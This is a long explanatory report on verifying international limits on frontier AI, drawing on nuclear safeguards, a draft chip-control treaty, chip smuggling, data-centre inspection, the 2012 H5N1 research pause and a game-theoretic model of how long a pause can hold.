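Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. These checks, called safeguards, should reveal a diversion early enough for other states to react.

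The IAEA first had to decide how much missing material matters. Its unit is the significant quantity, which it defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. Uranium is measured by how much uranium-235 it contains, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The threshold is 25 kilograms of that isotope in highly enriched uranium and 75 kilograms in low-enriched uranium, the usual reactor fuel.

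The agency also had to decide how quickly inspectors should notice a loss. It estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb if everything else were ready. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, spent reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Under the traditional timeliness goals, inspectors aimed to detect the sudden loss of a significant quantity within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Even the one-month goal was a compromise, since plutonium metal could be converted in 7 to 10 days.

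Inspectors compare each plant's books with what they find there. If B is the stock at the start of a period, R the receipts and production, D the shipments and other removals, and E the measured stock at the end, then

material unaccounted for = B + R − D − E.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and ships 100. Its books should show 520 kilograms. If measurements find 517, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for.

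A gap like this does not prove theft, because material sticks to pipes and instruments make errors. In a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a typical measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of noticing a loss, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the loss would have to be about 3.3 times the typical error, or more than 260 kilograms. The agency therefore also relies on seals and cameras. Chips are much easier to account for, because they are whole objects with serial numbers that inspectors can count exactly.

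Accounting has exposed at least one false declaration. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams, but the International Atomic Energy Agency analyzed samples and found that it had done so several times. North Korea then refused to let inspectors visit two waste sites that might have shown how much it had made.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq's declared nuclear material passed regular inspections throughout the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered an advanced weapons programme. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Policy and the IAEA* (2002) notes that Iraq had outwardly complied in full with its safeguards obligations. The country had been trying to enrich uranium in facilities it never declared. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors were already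 visiting, but they mostly saw the places where Iraq kept its declared material.

The press had speculated about secret work for years, but the IAEA recalls having no hard information. When its inspectors arrived in 1991, their leads came from national governments, which passed on edited versions of what they knew.

According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraqi officials later admitted that they had also planned to divert all their declared highly enriched uranium after the routine inspection of November 1990 and have it ready for a weapon by April 1991. Inspectors visited about every six months, so they might well have found out too late, but the Gulf War interrupted the plan.

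In 1993 the agency started Programme 93+2, a reform meant to verify that states' declarations were not only correct but also complete, with nothing left out. The reform led to the Additional Protocol of May 1997, under which states report on more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines, and give inspectors access to more places. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* notes that states can choose whether to accept it.

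Inspectors also began to wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. In Iran in 2003, they used this method to find particles of highly enriched uranium that did not fit the government's account of its programme. But an Iranian opposition group had publicly revealed the enrichment site at Natanz the year before. Although the reform made inspectors better at investigating a suspicious site, they still depended on others to tell them where to look.

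### A draft treaty for chips

One of the most detailed AI counterparts to nuclear safeguards comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and require approval for those above 10²². This amounts to a halt in frontier development, so it goes much further than pacing. Its accounting rules could still serve a milder agreement:

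- Each country declares every group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keeps it in a facility open to inspection.
- Within 120 days, each country submits a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
- Anyone who wants to move chips gives 14 days' notice and waits for approval from the coalition's technical body.
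- Broken chips stay on the books until the technical body certifies their destruction.
- Monitors follow new chips from the factory until a declared site installs them. A factory that monitors cannot track has to stop making AI chips.

The last rule is more practical than it sounds because a few companies control key parts of the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. But China is building its own supply chain, so monitors would also need access to Chinese factories.

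Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. They divide the problem into tracking new chips, controlling the use of known chips, and finding hidden ones. Most of the attention has gone to controlling known chips. They think strict versions of the first two tasks are technically possible today, since governments could stop chip production or switch off a declared site if all else failed. Finding hidden chips is the weakest part, and it gets harder as the number of chips needed for a breach falls. (They did not consider legal or commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other.)

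The treaty sets an ambitious timetable for this part, which is the weakest. Authorities would register all clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters would take two years. For suspicious sites, the treaty borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the right to demand one may be of little use if exercising it amounts to a public accusation.

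### How long a hidden cluster would need

The number of chips that a party could safely leave undeclared depends on how fast they could complete a forbidden run. If a party has N undeclared chips with a top speed of s operations a second, and it achieves a fraction u of that speed, then a run of C operations takes

t = C / (N × s × u).

Suppose a country has 1,000 undeclared H100s. With low-precision arithmetic, each can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Scher and colleagues assume that a developer achieves half of this. (The earlier power estimates assumed higher-precision training, at less than half this speed.) A run of 10²⁴ operations would then take about 11.7 days. If the threshold were halved, the chips would reach it in just under 6 days. If they achieved only a quarter of their top speed, the original run would take about 23 days.

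The same formula gives a rough AI equivalent of the significant quantity, which is the number of chips that could complete a forbidden run before the next check. Here, that means within the 90 days between register updates.

| Threshold (operations) | Time for 1,000 undeclared chips | Chips that reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²³ | 6 days | 65 |
| 10²⁴ | 12 days | 130 |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 years | 6,500 |
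| 10²⁶ | 3.2 years | 13,000 |

A strict threshold is therefore much harder to verify than a lenient one. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would have to find clusters of about 13,000 chips, which satellites can usually detect. With MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, they would have to find clusters of about 130 chips, which would fit into a couple of shipping containers, judging by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. Sixteen chips, the most the treaty lets anyone keep undeclared, would take two years to reach MIRI's limit.

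Each time better algorithms forced the parties to halve the threshold, the smallest number of hidden chips that inspectors must detect would halve too. The calculation assumes the hidden chips work well together, which they may not if they are scattered or poorly connected.

### Chips without a known owner

Current records are far too incomplete to find 130 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

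Locating chips is harder than counting them. The data centres that Epoch AI has identified hold only about 15 percent of the chips, or 3 million. Epoch AI looked only for very large sites and used public sources, so governments with access to sales records and tax filings should do much better. They would need to, because if 1 percent of a million missing chips ended up in one place, those 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months.

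American export controls are the closest thing to a practical test of how well anyone can track AI chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country. The upper figure is ten times the lower one, which shows how little anyone outside the smuggling trade knew about its size.

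On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. In his prepared text, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that no company could stop smuggling alone and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them.

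The senators wanted to know how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting them to China. Jensen Huang "could not, or would not" provide a figure, Chris McGuire writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. McGuire also reports that Nvidia put the company on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but that it continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers.

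If that report is right, even a careful manufacturer can lose track of its chips after the first sale. A register would therefore have to record every later sale, which is why the draft treaty calls for notice of every transfer. The US government has taken a small step towards this. Since 16 November, it has required exporters to get a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which at least creates a record of the first destination.

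Smuggling under export controls is an imperfect guide to cheating under a treaty. Chinese buyers smuggle chips because they cannot buy them legally, but the treaty would generally allow sales between its members, so ordinary companies would have less reason to hide their purchases. A government planning a breakout would have more reason to hide them, and it could order its own customs officers to help.

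### Inside a declared data centre

Inspectors could start visiting declared sites almost at once. They would count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register, and install seals and cameras to stop anyone moving chips between visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as deployable now, but notes that they need a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A visit would reveal the site's layout, equipment and perhaps security arrangements to outsiders, but inspectors would not need to see any code.

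Nuclear inspectors can swab a surface and find evidence that somebody enriched uranium in the room years ago. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that forbidden and permitted computations leave no such physical traces. Inspectors at a data centre would therefore need records to know what the chips were used for before the inspection.

For each large job, the operator could record when it started, which chips it used and whether it was training a model. An auditor would compare the total chip-hours recorded with the number available. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the records credibly account for 95 percent of them, 360,000 remain unexplained. At the speed assumed above, that is enough for 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than MIRI's limit but only about 1 percent of 10²⁶. These unexplained chip-hours are the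 computing equivalent of material unaccounted for, and enforcing a low threshold again requires much better records.

AI companies already keep logs for their own use, but there is no common format for inspectors and no agreed way to show that the logs have not been falsified. The logs would also reveal a company's priorities, such as how much computing it uses for each project. Anthropic would not let METR finish a check of this kind. The logs would be more useful for a pacing agreement than a count of chips, because they could show whether a company had kept to a waiting period.

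Repeating part of the work is the most direct way to test a training record. A checker could take a copy of the model that the developer saved during training, continue training it with the declared code and data, and see whether the result matches the next saved copy. Small numerical differences between chips may prevent an exact match, so the parties would need to agree on a tolerance.

This would take fairly little compute. Repeating 1 percent of a run of 10²⁴ operations would occupy 16 H100s for about a week. If one in twenty of the declared segments were false, a checker who repeated 60 segments chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of including a false one. But recomputation tests only whether the declared work is real, so inspectors would have to use the chip-hour accounts to check for undeclared work.

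Repeating the work also requires the developer's code, data and unfinished model, which are its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that both sides trust not to leak these secrets, and admit that this is "a tall order". No such centre exists. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the traffic in and out of a cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust. The recording would be raw evidence of how the operator used the chips, but someone would still have to check whether that use was allowed.

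### Chips that report on themselves

Hardware could in principle do much of this checking without revealing the secrets. Huang says Nvidia has already deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. When the company first described this type of monitoring software in December 2025, chip owners could choose whether to install it. Optional software may help an honest owner track stolen chips, but a treaty could not depend on the owner's consent.

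More ambitious designs would have each chip certify what it has done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes signed certificates that would link a chip's activity to the operator's declaration that a job was training or serving users. Such a certificate is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it, and the paper notes that manufacturers' earlier attempts to build the necessary security features had exploitable flaws.

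*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes adding a secure processor to AI chips that could prove simple claims, such as how many operations a training run used, without revealing the model. It could also block forbidden jobs. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, MIRI's researchers knew of no significant progress since then, and expected mechanisms secure enough to deter a capable government to take another two to five years.

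A simpler option is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones outside it. A group could still answer users' questions, since text requires sending little data, but it could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in a large training run. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment. The limit would suit a halt but would be much less useful for pacing, which would still allow companies to train large models.

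| Check | What it establishes | What it could reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How many chips each party has, and where | Total computing capacity and future plans | Sales and licence records exist, but no international register |
| Site inspection | That the declared chips are present | Layout, equipment and security | Ready to use |
| Records of training runs | How the operator says it used the chips | Dates, sizes and purposes of projects | Company logs exist, but no agreed standard |
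| Recomputation | That a sample of the records is true | Code, data and the model itself | Research stage |
| Location reports from chips | Roughly where a chip is | The site's location | Early versions in use, not secure against governments |
| Certificates of use from chips | What kind of work a chip did | Possibly very little | Proposed, with some components available |
| Limits on connections | That chips cannot join a large run | Network design | Proposed, using mostly existing equipment |

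All of these methods track hardware, so they could miss a discovery that greatly reduces the computing power needed for training. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on the research itself, from whistleblowers and search warrants to reviews of training code. Some are not ready to use, and Scher acknowledges that some might prove undesirable.

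### When inspection itself is a threat

Even a perfect inspection system may be unacceptable to the people it inspects. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) observe that a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side look around, but an inspector who confirms that a military base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An arms control deal has to be transparent enough to expose cheating without giving the inspecting side a dangerous advantage, and sometimes no level of inspection satisfies both conditions.

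Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, a deal without inspections can hold only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which is the most the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is the gain from arming successfully compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is a cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

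If λ is 10 percent, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1, the expected gain from cheating is 3. If the other state would detect 20 percent of attempts, the expected loss is 2.8, so cheating is worthwhile. If inspections raised detection to 50 percent and revealed nothing else, the expected loss would rise to 5.5 and the deal would hold. But if the inspections also made the inspected state much easier to attack or overthrow, that state would refuse them and the deal would fail.

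The historical evidence fits this fairly well. In the 1990s, after losing most of its weapons programmes, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. That fear had some basis, because American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services. The obstruction made Iraq look as if it were hiding weapons, and contributed to the 2003 war.

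Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period limited the construction of large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

Verifying limits on AI could be very difficult. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is deeply embedded in both, because inspectors then need a great deal of access to detect a breach. The same chips can run a chatbot, do work for an intelligence agency or train a forbidden model. A register of data centres would also show a rival which sites to attack. MIRI's researchers see an advantage in concentrating chips,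 which makes them easier to disable if a country breaks the treaty, and they would allow mechanisms for switching chips off remotely. A government that expected its rival to misuse either option would have a good reason to hide some of its chips, even if it had no plans for a forbidden training run.

Scher and colleagues concede that verification risks leaking sensitive information, but argue that racing towards superintelligence would be worse. A government will find that persuasive only if it shares their view of the danger. Their treaty also includes measures to limit leaks. Inspectors could examine code and data on site but not take them away, and sensitive facilities could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. These measures make the treaty easier to accept, but they also weaken inspection at the military sites where a rival would most suspect a secret project.

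A better reply is that inspectors can sometimes work from outside. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors stood at the gates of each other's former missile factories. They could weigh the vehicles that came out and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factories. Coe and Vaynman accept that states agreed to inspections in the rare cases where they thought the risk to their security was mild. Inspectors at the gates of a data centre could similarly check that no chips left, and measure its power use and network traffic. Like satellite images, these measurements would be more useful for verifying a halt than for verifying pacing.

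The secure processors that Petrie and colleagues propose would address the problem more fully, because they could report only a total number of operations. Each side would first have to be convinced that the other had not tampered with the processor or built a backdoor into it. Publishing the design and letting both sides take apart randomly chosen chips would help.

The trade-off is less severe for an agreement among American companies. None of them would have to admit a rival's staff, and a government inspector who leaked a company's secrets could go to prison. A domestic agency could therefore probably start with full access to training records, while the United States and China exchanged only chip counts and visits to the largest sites. But if secure hardware is two to five years away, any international agreement before then would have to depend on human inspectors, who are also the most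 likely to see what the inspected country wants to keep secret.

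## How long a pause can hold

Monitoring has to last as long as the pause, which can go on much longer than planned. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause that lasted 369 days.

### Sixty days that became a year

The letter that began the pause had 39 signers. Three of them initiated it: Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, and Adolfo García-Sastre of Mount Sinai in New York. Fouchier and Kawaoka ran the laboratories that had made the transmissible bird flu viruses. The signers agreed to stop any research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and not to experiment with live viruses that already spread between ferrets.

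Fouchier acknowledged that the researchers worried governments would stop their work, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012). Anthony Fauci, whose institute at the NIH had funded both experiments, said they did not want an open-ended pause and that 60 days was a reasonable start. Michael Osterholm, a member of the government's biosecurity advisory board, called it "overambitious" to expect an international plan so soon.

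Osterholm was right. In mid-February, a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva recommended continuing the pause until authorities had clarified the safety and security conditions for the research. The researchers agreed, replacing the pause's end date with this condition about a month before it was due to end. Butler (2012), in *Freeze on mutant-flu research set to thaw*, reports that the pause affected only a handful of groups, most of them with NIH funding.

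At a meeting in New York in July, Fouchier argued that the original conditions for restarting the research had been met. But Fauci asked the researchers to wait for an "open and transparent process addressing the fundamental principles", a broader requirement than the one agreed in Geneva. He left open whether a new government body to oversee such research would have to exist first (CIDRAP's *Fauci urges continuing pause on risky H5N1 studies* (2012)).

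Countries were also reaching different conclusions about containment. Dutch advisers still thought an enhanced version of the second-highest level was adequate, Canada required the highest level, and the United States had not decided. In October, *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) argued that scientists with their own government's approval should resume, and that it was unreasonable to wait for every country. Yet in December, Fauci said that even signers without American money were informally waiting for the American funding rules (CIDRAP, *Experts at NIH meeting say H5N1 research moratorium may end soon*, 2012).

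The pause on avian flu transmission research ended before its aims had been met everywhere. On 23 January 2013, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013) declared the pause over because its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". The 40 signers told scientists not to restart if they were in countries that were still undecided or were working abroad with US funding. Research could therefore resume in the Netherlands and China, in the rest of the European Union in principle, and in Canada at the highest containment level. The United States and Japan were still reviewing their rules.

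Fouchier's own laboratory could restart only the work that the NIH did not fund. WFSU (2013) reports that the Dutch experiments resumed about a week before the American rules came out on 21 February. Collins and Fauci (2013), in *Statement of Drs. Collins and Fauci concerning intention to lift moratorium*, said that American-funded researchers everywhere had agreed to wait for those rules.

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) lists the seven criteria that a project had to meet under the American rules. For example, the virus had to be one that could evolve naturally, and there had to be no safer way to answer the same question. Officials above the funding agency had to confirm that a project met all seven. This was a much better test for restarting than the one agreed in Geneva, which only required the authorities to decide on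 some conditions, but it came four weeks after the researchers had ended the pause.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the end of the moratorium "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits (CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013)). An editorial in *Nature* agreed that this assessment was missing but said the year had brought better explanations of the safety precautions. The condition for ending the moratorium did not mention the size of the risk, so it could have been met, as Fouchier held, even if the risk was still unknown, as Ebright held.

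In May 2013, a team at China's Harbin Veterinary Research Institute reported that hybrids it had made from H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic virus could spread between guinea pigs. The researchers said they had done all the experiments before the pause began, according to CIDRAP's *Study: Lab-made H5N1-H1N1 viruses spread in guinea pigs* (2013). They may well have, but the pause letter had not asked laboratories to record work already under way, so readers had to take the dates on trust.

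### A date, a condition or a decision

A pause with a fixed end date is the easiest to check, but it ends on that date whether or not the danger has passed. The Soviet Union prepared its 1961 nuclear tests during a pause with no fixed end, and a published end date would make such preparation easier because everyone would know when to be ready.

A condition is checkable if it refers to something outsiders can see. The American funding pause of 2014 was to last until the government adopted a new policy, and anyone could tell whether it had, though adoption didn't show that the policy was good. The germline editing summit's condition of broad societal consensus is much closer to what people care about, but nobody can check it.

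If a pause ends by decision, an outsider can check only that the right people made that decision. When the whaling commission voted for its moratorium in 1982, it promised to review the effects by 1990 and consider new catch limits. Setting new limits takes a three-quarters majority, which whaling countries have never had, so the moratorium is still in force. The influenza pause had the opposite problem, since the researchers who wanted to resume work also made the decision to end it.

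Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks for suitable ending conditions for an agreement that limits training compute. None of the past treaties in Finke's survey specifies criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has done its job. They mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early. The paper grades possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger and how easily the parties could verify them:

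| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Developers can prepare for the date |
| Extraordinary events let a country withdraw | Low | Low | Other countries may dispute the reason |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Someone who wants the limit to stay could cause one |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | A country whose membership is essential could hold out |
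| Safety research and society's preparations reach an agreed level | High | Medium | Experts may not agree on the level |

Even a clear safety test can mislead. Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which testers with a strong incentive to succeed tried to make an AI system produce harmful output. They spent 3,000 hours trying, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If an agreement had used the first test as its restart condition, the parties could have verified a wrong result.

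Finke therefore recommends starting with a fixed period and adding a condition later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This would give the experts time, but a country that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. A shorter pause would have the same problem if the parties had to agree on each extension.

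A country could also withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. North Korea showed how a country can exploit a notice period. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 2003 it claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice.

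### The clock in Gan's model

Another reason five years may be too long is that a secret breakout could get faster the longer both sides comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds this in a model of a pause between a leading country and a follower. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that neither country does any capability research during the pause, but both keep adding chips.

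The model's measure of capability, F, is 0 when AI automates the engineering of machine learning systems and 1 when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If K is a country's total compute and x is the share it spends on capability research, then

speed of progress = φ(F) × √(xK).

The factor φ(F), which represents how much AI helps with research, rises tenfold between the two milestones. Speed grows with the square root of compute, so a country needs four times the compute to double its speed. Compute doubles every six months, so a country's research capacity doubles every year. At full speed, the leader would go from the first milestone to the second in 18 months, covering the second half of the distance in only the last three months.

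The follower starts six months behind and has two sources of progress, its own research and diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

Gan sets δ at about 0.106, so diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. It supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. If the leader stops, there is less left to learn as the follower gets closer, and the last part of the gap depends on its own research. A simplified version of the model shows the effect. If own research runs at a constant speed a and the initial gap is G, the follower catches up after

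T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

If diffusion at first contributes 3.9 times as much to a follower's progress as its own research does, the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month lead. A leader can therefore pause for more months than it is ahead.

During a mutual pause, the capability gap stays the same, but a secret programme has more chips the later it starts. After 24 months of compliance, the follower's own research would run four times as fast as at the start. Diffusion would be no faster, so the time the follower needs to catch up would fall by only about half, from 12 months to 5.74. After 12 months of compliance, it would be 8.61 months.

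The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. A fixed deadline for detection therefore becomes inadequate as the pause continues. Finding a breakout within ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause, but from month 12 the follower would overtake the leader before the ten months were up.

### When monitoring is worth its cost

For monitoring to be worthwhile, it has to be good enough to deter a breakout and cheap enough that both countries still prefer the agreement to a race. Gan gives each country a payoff, before the cost of monitoring, for each outcome:

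- C = 2.5 if both keep the pause.
- R = 1.0 if both race.
- B = 3.2 for a country that breaks out and meets no response in time.
- W = 0.6 for a country that waits while the other breaks out.

Suppose that monitors looking at a secret programme would make m findings a month on average. They then detect it within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other country restarts and both end up racing. Cheating does not pay if

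m ≥ ln[(B − R) / (C − R)] / w.

With these payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. At the start of the pause w is 12, so 0.032 findings a month are enough. Each country pays η for each unit of m, and will not pay more than it gains from avoiding a race:

m ≤ (C − R) / η.

Gan sets η at 27, which makes the upper limit 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 0.383 × 27/1.5 = 6.89 months. The follower's window shrinks to that length at month 18.9. At month 18, monitoring uses up almost all of the gain from cooperating. At month 24, the loss from monitoring would be 1.8, more than the gain of 1.5, so both countries would rather race than accept monitoring.

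Several changes move that date:

| Change to the example | Shortest workable window (months) | Last month the pause is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
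| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | 6.89 | Never |

With cheaper monitoring, the date is month 31.8. The example pause lasts 36 months, so after month 31.8 the scheduled restart would come before a secret programme could catch up.

Matched safety research, in which the follower does as much as the leader, would make a compliant pause safer for both countries, so each would lose more by ending it. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the game, lowering its assumed risk from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. The gain holds as long as checking the safety research adds no more than about 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

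### How much weight the dates can bear

Month 18.9 is too uncertain a date to plan a treaty around. Gan presents the example as a scenario and takes several of its main numbers, including the 18 months and the 12-month catch-up time, from the AI Futures Project's judgments. No data support the payoffs or the cost of monitoring. Some inputs affect the date less than others, and doubling the time between the two milestones moves it only to month 19.1.

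The payoffs matter much more. The example assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. Gan's simulation of the same race puts the chance at 80 percent, and at 2.3 percent if both pause for 36 months. With these figures, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, and the follower knows this. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only at month 6.1, after enough safety research, and the agreement stops being supportable at month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 28 percent risk, the agreement is supportable for only about three days.

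In the model, deterrence can also work even if most breakouts would succeed. At the start, the cheapest sufficient monitoring would catch only 32 percent of breakouts in time, which is enough for a government that cares only about expected payoffs. A government that insisted on a 90 percent chance of catching a breakout in time would need 0.19 findings a month. That would cost 5.2, more than three times the gain from the agreement, so such a government would join only if monitoring cost less than a third as much.

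The cost of monitoring in the model covers only resources, and Gan notes that it leaves out the security cost of transparency that Coe and Vaynman describe. Including that cost could easily prevent an agreement. If the cost per unit of monitoring rose from 27 to more than 47, the pause could not hold even on the first day. The model also assumes that every finding is true. In practice, a false alarm could start the race that both countries were trying to avoid.

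Overtaking a paused leader also might not be decisive. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start and meets no response overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if it can do something valuable with a temporary lead, such as attacking the other side's computer systems.

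If chips accumulate while capability stands still, a secret programme can move faster later in the pause, whatever payoffs one assumes. The direction of this effect is more reliable than the dates. Inspectors could miss it completely if they see an unchanged gap between the two countries' models.

### What a cap on chips would change

Gan's proof that the window shrinks holds only if compute keeps growing. If the agreement also froze each country's total compute, a secret programme in month 30 would be no faster than one in month 1. The window would stay at 12 months or more, and under the example's other assumptions the pause could last indefinitely.

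A partial cap would help too. If compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six, the follower's research capacity would take twice as long to reach any given level. Gan's equations imply that the window would still be longer than 6.89 months when the 36-month pause ended.

The parties could check such a cap partly by counting chips as they leave the factory. Gan's pause stops only capability research, so companies can keep buying chips to serve more customers. A cap would limit that business too, which would make the pause more expensive, and governments might value the agreement less.

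A cap on chips would not stop people from finding better ways to use them. If a secret programme could draw on these improvements at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, its effective compute would still double every eight months with no new chips. The clock would run three quarters as fast, and the pause would be supportable until at least month 25. The improvements should come more slowly if the agreement stopped most capability research, but the parties would have to verify that too.

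### A five-year pause and faster research

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, includes a much longer pause. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training takes place only in audited clusters, and research is transparent.

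If compute doubled every six months, research capacity would be 16 times as high after four years. Under Gan's equations, a secret programme would then need only about two months to catch up, with a year of the pause still to go. This estimate is rough because Gan's example freezes development at a much earlier milestone than Plan A does. Still, Plan A would probably need a limit on chip growth, very fast detection, or both. A series of shorter pauses would not solve the problem unless the parties made some progress between them, because chips would keep accumulating.

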